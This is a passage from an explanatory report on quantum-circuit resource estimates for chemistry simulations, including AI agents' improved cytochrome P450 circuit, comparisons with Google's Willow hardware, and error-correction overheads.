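The third row corrects a mismatch in the published estimate, which took the floor from one version of the energy formula and the lowest energy from a slightly different one. This overstated the difference between the floor and the lowest energy by about 0.6 hartrees. The researchers also stored each rotation angle in 13 bits instead of 15 and added the 16-qubit register that holds the phase.

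The largest change is in the fourth row. Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026) studied how to fit chemistry calculations onto smaller machines in *A Denser Planar Surface Code*. Among other things, their circuits load rotation angles in batches and recompute some index values when needed instead of storing them. With these methods, the baseline has 21% more T gates per step than the published circuit but 58% fewer qubits.

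The new circuit reduces the cost by a factor of 5.2 compared with the published estimate and 2.49 compared with the updated one. The second figure is the fairer measure of what the agents contributed, because the other factor of 2.1 comes from corrections and previously published techniques. Low and colleagues designed the 2025 circuit mainly to reduce Toffoli gates, not to minimize *Q*·*T*, and they noted that a search for the lowest space-time cost could improve it. The 5.2 figure is still a reasonable measure of how far the cost of this calculation has fallen since early 2025.

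The researchers assembled the updated baseline themselves from published parts, so someone else might find a better one. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* describes a version for this problem that uses 271 qubits rather than 333, although its active volume is 3.2 times that of the faster version in the same paper.

### One-hot registers

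The factor of 2.49 is the product of 1.67 times fewer T gates per step, 1.44 times fewer qubits and 3% fewer steps. The saving in steps comes mostly from a better upper limit on the lowest energy, which the agents calculated from an approximate state and checked in Lean. The other two savings come largely from a different way of storing a choice.

In each walk step, the circuit selects a term of the energy formula in superposition. The term acts on a particular blend of the 58 orbitals. The circuit uses 57 rotations to turn this blend into a single orbital, acts on that orbital, and then reverses the rotations. Each blend needs its own rotation angles, so the circuit has to look them up.

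The baseline stores the choice as a binary number and uses table lookups to write the angles into a 247-qubit register, 19 angles at a time. A one-hot register has a separate qubit for every item, and only the chosen item's qubit is 1. With four items and three-bit angles, the two methods look like this:

| Item | Binary, *a* and *b* | One-hot, *h*₀ to *h*₃ | Angle bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 1000 | 010 |
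| 1 | 01 | 0100 | 011 |
| 2 | 10 | 0010 | 110 |
| 3 | 11 | 0001 | 001 |

The first angle bit is *h*₂, the second is *h*₀ ⊕ *h*₁ ⊕ *h*₂ and the third is *h*₁ ⊕ *h*₃. The circuit can compute all three with CNOTs, which add nothing to *Q*·*T*. Computing the first bit directly from the binary number would take an AND, since it is 1 only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Building the one-hot register also takes an AND, to compute *h*₃ from *a* and *b*, and CNOTs and an X gate then produce the other three register bits. But the circuit builds the register once and can then compute any number of angle bits from it.

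The disadvantage of one-hot storage is that it needs more qubits. A binary register can number P450's 319 blends with nine qubits, but a full one-hot register would need 319. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* found one-hot storage slightly worse than binary for this reason and suggested mixing the two.

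The agents found a mixture that works well. The circuit represents 290 blends as pairs on 145 one-hot qubits, and one more qubit, *s*, records which blend in the pair is selected. Each walk step goes through the rotations twice, and the second pass handles the remaining 29 blends.

Choosing within a pair would normally take an extra AND for every angle bit. The baseline already uses one AND per bit so that a control qubit, *c*, can switch the rotation on or off, and the new circuit makes the same gate do both jobs. Let *M*₀ and *M*₁ be the angle bit for the first and second blend of the chosen pair, and let *M*₀₁ be 1 only if both are 1. CNOTs can compute all three from the one-hot register. The circuit then calculates

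(α ⊕ *M*₁)(β ⊕ *M*₀) ⊕ *M*₀₁,

where β is *c* AND *s*, and α is *c* ⊕ β.

- If *c* is 0, α and β are both 0. The product *M*₁*M*₀ equals *M*₀₁, so the result is 0 and the rotation is off.
- If *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, the result is *M*₀.
- If *c* is 1 and *s* is 1, the result is *M*₁.

That bit needs only one AND, for the multiplication, and β adds one more for each rotation. Most of the reduction in qubits comes from no longer needing the 247-qubit angle register.

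| Part of a walk step | T gates in the baseline | T gates in the new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Preparing the weights, inner stage | 5,888 | 2,264 |
| Preparing the weights, outer stage | 1,032 | 598 |
| Swapping spins | 928 | 464 |
| Decoding the choice | 264 | 440 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

These totals exclude reflections and the control of phase estimation. The new circuit's figures are for the first 45,440 steps, when it can borrow 11 qubits of the phase register as workspace. In the last 127 steps, it has no qubits to borrow, and each step takes 37,642 T gates.

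One-hot storage also reduces the T gates needed for the inner stage of the weight preparation. The first two rows account for 96% of the T gates saved. The new circuit also saves T gates on spin swaps. The baseline rotates only the spin-up qubits, so it has to swap the spin-down qubits into their place and back. The only effect of swapping two qubits is to flip the sign of one combination of their values, (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2. The new circuit therefore computes whether an odd number of the 58 pairs are in that combination and, if so, flips one sign. It can use the result for two blocks of swaps, which halves the T gates.

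Reading angles from a one-hot register takes many CNOTs, as does an ordinary table lookup. *Q*·*T* does not include these CNOTs. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* found that Clifford gates account for most of the resources lookups use on active-volume hardware, so the 2.49 may be different there.

### Preparing the starting state

Like Low and colleagues in 2025, Shirobokov and colleagues assume a perfect starting state, so their count leaves out repeated runs. In contrast, *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) gives resources for P450 models at three levels of error in the starting state, from 1% to 10%.

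Preparing even an approximate state can take many gates. For a 76-orbital model of the nitrogenase cluster FeMoco, Low and colleagues estimated that preparation would take 0.76 to 1.3 billion Toffoli gates, about as many as the phase estimation. If preparing the P450 state took as many T gates as the new circuit and needed no extra qubits, the reduction would fall from 2.49-fold to about 2.0-fold.

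### Classical computers have solved this model

A quantum computer may not be necessary for these 58 orbitals. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) is a classical method that stores the electrons' state as a chain of tables, one per orbital, and improves them in turn. Larger tables give more accurate energies but take more computation. In *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method* (2024), Menczer, van Damme and colleagues applied DMRG to the same 63 electrons and 58 orbitals on a single computer with eight graphics processors. They found that the doublet and quartet energies were within about 0.1 millihartree of each other and that the sextet energy was higher.

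The energy gap between the two states is a tenth of the error allowed in the quantum circuit, so the circuit could not reliably determine which state is lower. Reducing the permitted error to 0.1 millihartree would take about ten times as many walk steps.

Similarly, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reports a classical estimate of the energy of its 76-orbital model of FeMoco, the other standard benchmark, to within about 1.6 millihartrees.

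Shirobokov and colleagues accept that DMRG can solve the P450 model, but argue that this doesn't determine the order of the real enzyme's spin states. The model leaves out dynamic correlation, the many small ways electrons avoid one another. Including it takes more orbitals, and Menczer and colleagues also called for larger sets of orbitals. The 58-orbital model remains a common benchmark, and Shirobokov and colleagues expect their circuit improvements to work for larger models too.

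That is plausible, but the gain could be smaller. The number of one-hot qubits grows with the number of blends. Under the same pairing scheme, the 76-orbital FeMoco model would need about 450, compared with 145 for the P450 model, although it has only 18 more orbitals. Designers could let each qubit represent more than two blends, but that would take more T gates.

Adding more orbitals may not make the calculation accurate enough. At the end of November, Langkabel and colleagues used DMRG with 50 orbitals to calculate the energy barrier for a P450 enzyme's reaction with the blood thinner warfarin. Their result, 38.5 kilocalories per mole, was higher than the experimental value. They attribute the error to missing dynamic correlation, which they say even larger sets of orbitals cannot recover. They plan to estimate this correlation separately with another classical method, and have already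 started DMRG calculations with 76 and 100 orbitals.

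## Why the gains were proved and not run on Google's processors

Several researchers on the Gemini 4 paper belong to the group that builds Google's quantum processors, but they had no machine that could run the new circuits. Google's best-protected logical qubit takes up almost an entire chip, while the smallest new circuit needs 100 logical qubits and the largest needs 6,033. Shirobokov and colleagues describe their method as a way to design "algorithms that today's classical and quantum computers cannot test".

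### Google's hardware in late 2026

Google's current chip, Willow, dates from December 2024 and has a grid of 105 superconducting qubits. Chen and Devoret's *Our quantum hardware* (2025) gives its accuracy after later improvements as 99.97% for single-qubit gates, 99.88% for two-qubit gates and 99.5% for readout. A two-qubit gate therefore fails about once in 830 uses.

Error correction helps only if physical errors are rare enough that the code removes more errors than its additional qubits introduce. Willow was the first Google chip with error rates below this threshold for the surface code. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), each increase of two in the code distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest patch, at distance 7, used 101 physical qubits and had a 0.143% chance of a logical error in each code cycle.

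Google has since lowered that error rate to 0.077% per cycle. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025) describes how Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind used a learning program to tune more than a thousand of the chip's control settings, which helped reduce errors. At that rate, with each cycle taking 1.1 microseconds, a stored logical qubit would last about 1.4 milliseconds on average before an error.

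Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it, and T gates also need magic states. In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025) used cultivation on Willow to make magic states with an error of about 1 in 10,000, 40 times lower than without it. About 8% of attempts passed all the checks, including the extra ones needed to measure such a small error. *Science* published the result in October 2026, as Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic*. The team also moved cultivated states into a distance-5 patch, but the errors in a patch that small outweigh the improvement.

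Google's roadmap has six milestones, and Chen and Devoret count the first two as complete. Google Quantum AI's *Our quantum computing roadmap* lists the third as a long-lived logical qubit. QNI's *Google Quantum AI*, an unofficial profile last checked in May 2026, still placed the programme at the second milestone. It gave the final target as a machine with about a million physical qubits by the end of the decade.

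Other machines have run calculations on more logical qubits. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes one that used 70. That is not far below the 100 qubits the arcsin routine uses, but the number of qubits doesn't measure how many T gates such a machine could perform before an error.

### What the circuits need

Shirobokov and colleagues compare their circuits with three projected generations of fault-tolerant machines. They cite the physicist John Preskill's projection of roughly one million operations for the earliest generation, and give typical numbers of qubits and T gates for the next two.

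| | Logical qubits | T gates | Qubits × T gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | 100 | 3,698 | 3.70 × 10⁵ |
| Cytochrome P450 | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |
| Fusion, average run | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ |
| Photochemistry | 6,033 | 1.00 × 10¹¹ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| *Early machine* | not specified | not specified | *about 10⁶ operations* |
| *Medium-term machine* | *about 10³* | *about 10⁹* | *10¹²* |
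| *Application-scale machine* | *about 10⁴* | *about 10¹¹* | *10¹⁵* |

The medium-term machine is also called a "teraquop" machine because it could perform 10¹² reliable logical operations, or 1,000 qubits times a billion steps. The early machine's limit, counted the same way, is a million operations. If each T gate takes one step, the arcsin routine would fit well within that limit. The P450 circuit would exceed it by a factor of 437,000, and the fusion and photochemistry circuits by factors of about 460 million and 610 million.

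The later machines are a closer match. Published estimates for the medium-term machine range from 500 to 2,000 logical qubits and from 300 million to 3 billion T gates. Both the new P450 circuit and its baseline, which had 481 qubits and 2.26 billion T gates, are within those limits. For the application-scale machine, the estimates range from 5,000 to 20,000 qubits and from 30 to 300 billion T gates. The fusion and photochemistry baselines needed 959 billion and 804 billion T gates, about three times the upper estimate. The new circuits need about 100 billion each, which is in the middle of the range. The agents' work would therefore make these two calculations possible on a machine that researchers already have in mind.

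No large enough machine exists yet, and several of the algorithms are also incomplete. Every gate of the arcsin circuit is specified, but all three simulations still need circuits that prepare their starting states. The fusion and photochemistry simulations also need a final readout, and the photochemistry simulation needs its rotation angles. Parallel search has no definite T-gate count until someone supplies an actual oracle.

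The simulations also need magic states with much lower error rates. Rosenfeld and colleagues say some simulations can tolerate between one error in a million and one in 100 million per magic state. At one in 100 million, the P450 circuit would still average 13 faulty T gates per run. To bring the average down to 0.01, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹¹, about ten million times lower than the rate demonstrated on Willow.

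### Converting the counts into hours and physical qubits

Running times and machine sizes depend on assumptions about the hardware. In their 2026 surface-code design, Low and colleagues assume one physical error per thousand operations, a code cycle of one microsecond and a reaction time of 10 microseconds. The reaction time is how long the control system takes to process a measurement result and choose the next operation. Since every T gate ends in a measurement, a machine that runs T gates one at a time can perform at most one every 10 microseconds.

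The physical size depends on the code distance *d*. In simulations by Low and colleagues, a surface-code patch taking part in an operation had about a

3.5⁻ᵈ/30

chance of a logical error per cycle. The P450 circuit has 333 logical qubits and runs for 1.31 × 10¹⁰ cycles, which gives 4.4 × 10¹² chances for an error. To keep the overall risk at or below 1%, the error rate has to be at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per cycle. A distance of 25 is enough. Each patch then takes 2*d*², or 1,250, physical qubits. Doubling this to leave room for connections, as in Litinski's layout, gives 2,500 physical qubits per logical qubit, or about 830,000 in total.

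The same calculation for all four circuits, using the smallest odd distance that keeps the risk to about 1%, gives:

| | Time for the baseline | Time for the new circuit | Code distance | Physical qubits, without factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | 4.4 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 13 | 68,000 |
| Cytochrome P450 | 6.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 25 | 830,000 |
| Fusion, average run | 111 days | 12 days | 31 | 17 million |
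| Photochemistry | 93 days | 12 days | 31 | 23 million |

The distances and physical qubit counts are for the new circuits. One machine doing all 500 fusion runs in a row would need about 17 years, compared with 152 years for the baseline. The runs are independent, so 17 machines could finish in about a year.

These figures are rough, and the design of the machine could make them several times larger or smaller. In Litinski's layout each T gate takes *d* cycles instead of 10, which would lengthen the P450 calculation to about 9 hours and an average fusion run to 38 days. A machine with many factories could be faster if the circuit lets it run T gates in parallel.

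The number of physical qubits could also fall. Low and colleagues found a way to store idle logical qubits up to 4.5 times as densely as in ordinary patches. They estimate that 89,000 physical qubits could complete a calculation on FeMoco in just under a month, and that 1.1 million could complete it in 1.1 hours. Their FeMoco model needs 108 qubits to represent its electrons, close to the 116 in the P450 model. The new P450 circuit might benefit less, because dense storage is slow to access and the circuit reads its large one-hot register throughout every walk step.

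According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google opens quantum computer data center and R&D lab*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai described the goal as a thousand logical qubits, each made of a thousand physical qubits, and the company hoped to have a commercial system by 2029. By the estimates above, a machine of that size, with a million physical qubits, could hold the P450 circuit with about 170,000 qubits left for factories. The fusion circuit would need 17 such machines joined together, and the photochemistry circuit would need 23.

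All of this assumes better physical qubits than Willow's. On the hardware that Low and colleagues assume, raising the code distance by two makes logical errors about 12 times rarer, whereas the factor measured on Willow was 2.14. If it stayed at 2.14, the P450 circuit would need a distance of about 79, and each patch would take about 12,500 physical qubits instead of 1,250. The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI* (2024) quotes Google's estimate that, at the error rates of the time, reaching a logical error rate of one in a million might take more than a thousand physical qubits per patch. The P450 circuit needs a logical error rate hundreds of millions of times lower than that. Making physical qubits more reliable would therefore help these circuits more than simply adding qubits.

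### A run would not measure the gate count

Running the new circuits, even on a large enough machine, would not show that they contain fewer gates. A circuit is a list of gates, and the control computer needs that list, or a program that generates it, before the run starts. Anyone can therefore count the T gates without running the circuit. The circuit for the three-bit AND has 8 T gates, and running it would only return the value of *a* AND *b* AND *d*.

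An operator could time the run, but the result would depend on the machine's clock speed, factories and control electronics as well as the circuit. Comparing two circuits this way would also require running the baseline, which for fusion would take an average of 111 days per run.

The expected cost of parallel search is an exception, because the number of rounds varies from run to run. An operator could estimate it by averaging many runs. If the spread is about as large as the average, 10,000 runs would determine the average to within about 1%, but only for one list length, one number of marked items and one number of parallel queries. The Lean proof gives an upper bound for every list above some length.

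### What a run could show about correctness

A run can test whether a circuit gives the right answer, but only for a few cases at a time. At 0.037 seconds per run, testing the arcsin routine once on each of the 16,777,217 values of *y*, with the output register starting at 0, would take about a week. Repeating this for every starting value of the output register would take 1.3 million years.

Running the routine on all the inputs at once, in superposition, doesn't avoid the problem, because a measurement at the end returns only one input with its output. Other measurements can test the phases, but each run still yields a limited number of bits.

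Simulations are harder to check. The fusion theorem allows an error that could shift the probability of a measurement result by up to one percentage point. Detecting a shift of that size would take about 10,000 runs, which would leave a statistical uncertainty of half a percentage point. At 12 days each, the runs would take 336 years. They would test only one starting state and one length of simulated time, whereas the theorem covers every physically possible state of the electrons.

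The operator would also need to know the right answer. No classical method can supply an accurate enough one for fusion or photochemistry, which is why people want a quantum computer for these problems. But DMRG has already calculated the low-lying energies of the P450 model, so chemists could compare the energy from a single run of the P450 circuit with the classical value, provided they could prepare a good starting state. This makes P450 the best of the three simulations for a future test.

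If a run gave a wrong answer, the operator would have to work out whether the circuit or the machine was at fault. If the circuit had a checked proof, the fault would have to be in the hardware, in the software that translates the circuit into control signals, or in the specification.

### What only hardware can show

The proofs assume perfect gates, and the conversion into hours assumes that errors are independent, decoding is fast and every operation is as reliable as storage. Only experiments can test these assumptions, and experiments so far have found several problems.

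**Rare bursts of errors.** Error correction works best when errors strike different qubits independently. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* also tested simpler codes, which protect against only one type of error, up to distance 29. About once an hour, or once in three billion cycles, something caused many errors at once, which limited how low the logical error rate could go. At that rate, the arcsin routine would usually finish before a burst occurred, but bursts would hit the P450 calculation three or four times and an average fusion run almost 300 times. Increasing the distance does little against such bursts, so engineers have to find and remove their cause.

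**Decoding.** After each cycle, an ordinary computer has to work out from the checks which errors occurred. In the same experiment, the decoder kept up with a distance-5 patch for a million cycles, with an average delay of 63 microseconds. The time estimates above allow 10 microseconds for the whole control loop, including the decoder. If every T gate had to wait 63 microseconds, the P450 calculation would take 23 hours instead of 3.6, and an average fusion run would take 77 days. Larger patches also produce more data to decode.

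The best control settings for a chip drift over time. Operators normally stop the computation to recalibrate the chip, but they can't do that during a 12-day run without losing the quantum state. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* offers a possible solution, a learning program that keeps adjusting the settings based on errors the error-correcting code already detects. When the researchers deliberately introduced drift, the program kept the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable. However, they prepared a fresh state for every short run. In one long computation, the program would have to try slightly worse settings on the state it was meant to protect. Simulations up to code distance 15 suggest that this can work.

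*Q*·*T* leaves out Clifford gates and routing, but *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard both still are. The team, mostly from the University of Science and Technology of China, used a 107-qubit chip to merge, split, move and reshape distance-3 patches, and built logical gates from these operations. Moving a logical qubit from one patch to another preserved its state with a fidelity between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The logical CNOT had an average fidelity of 0.643, compared with 0.25 for a gate with completely random output. Part of the loss came from preparing and measuring the test states.

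The machine could avoid many CNOTs by absorbing them into measurements, as Litinski proposed, but it would still have to merge and split patches to make those measurements. The review *Quantum Technologies* (2026) concludes that logical gates, magic-state factories, routing and decoder failures usually cause more errors than storage does. Google's record for a stored logical qubit is therefore an optimistic guide to how well a whole circuit would run.

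These problems would affect the old and new circuits alike. They change how long users will wait for a machine and how many hours a calculation will take, but they have much less effect on the ratio between the two circuits. They could alter that ratio if one circuit moved qubits much more than the other.

### Could the arcsin routine go first?

The arcsin routine is the only one of the five results that might run on an early fault-tolerant machine. It needs exactly 100 qubits, and Willow has 105, so one might even think of running it on the bare physical qubits without error correction. T gates are easy on physical qubits, where they are ordinary single-qubit rotations. The trouble is the number of operations. If the routine had only one two-qubit gate for each of its 3,698 T gates, the chance of getting through all of them without an error would be

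0.9988³⁶⁹⁸ ≈ 1.2%.

The true chance is far lower, because every AND takes several CNOTs. Willow also connects only neighbouring qubits, so the chip would need many more gates to move values between distant ones.

An early fault-tolerant machine that averaged one error per million operations would do much better. The routine takes about 370,000 operations by the count above, so it would average 0.37 errors, and 69% of runs would have none. Magic states as good as those already cultivated on Willow would add another 0.37 errors on average, lowering the share of error-free runs to 48%. That is good enough for a test, because the operator can check each answer on an ordinary computer and repeat any run that fails. By the estimate above, a machine with about 68,000 physical qubits, 640 times as many as Willow, would reduce the errors from storage and logical operations to about 1% per run.

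Researchers would learn more about the machine than about the circuit from such a test, because they already know every correct answer and have a proof for the circuit. But a proved circuit with easily checked answers would make a good benchmark for new hardware. This one uses additions, table lookups and erasure by measurement, which are also the main operations in the large simulations. Wrong answers would show how often the machine fails, and the pattern of mistakes could help engineers locate the faults.

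A shorter version, for example on 8-bit numbers, could run sooner, but its success would not confirm the 25-bit result because it would be a different circuit with a different table and count.

### The gains under other ways of counting

Designers of early machines may want a measure that gives qubits more weight than *Q*·*T* does. If a circuit has *r* times fewer qubits and *s* times fewer T gates than its baseline, a measure of the form *Q*ᵃ*T*ᵇ improves by a factor of

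*r*ᵃ × *s*ᵇ.

All three simulations and the arcsin routine cut both counts, so they improve under any such measure with positive *a* and *b*, but by different factors.

| Measure | Arcsin | Fusion | Photochemistry | Cytochrome P450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits alone | 2.45 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| T gates alone | 119 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| *Q*·*T* | 292 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| *Q*³·*T* | 1,750 | 20 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
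| Physical qubits × hours | 620 | 13 | 9.3 | 2.5 |

The fourth row uses the weighting that Gidney chose for his factoring algorithm. It doubles the P450 gain but hardly changes the photochemistry gain, because the agents saved almost no qubits there. The last row uses the assumptions from the conversion above. Its gains are somewhat higher than the *Q*·*T* gains for three of the circuits because their baselines run longer on more qubits and need a larger code distance to stay reliable. For P450, the same distance is enough for both the baseline and the improved circuit.

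The first row matters most to someone who already has a machine of fixed size. A machine with 400 logical qubits could run the new P450 circuit but not the baseline. For photochemistry, only a machine with between 6,033 and 6,197 logical qubits could run the new circuit but not the baseline. On a larger machine, the new circuit's benefit is a shorter run.

On a machine with many factories, running time would depend instead on T depth, the number of layers of T gates. The new fusion circuit would lose its time advantage only if the baseline fit more than nine times as many T gates into each layer. For P450, a factor of 1.7 would be enough.
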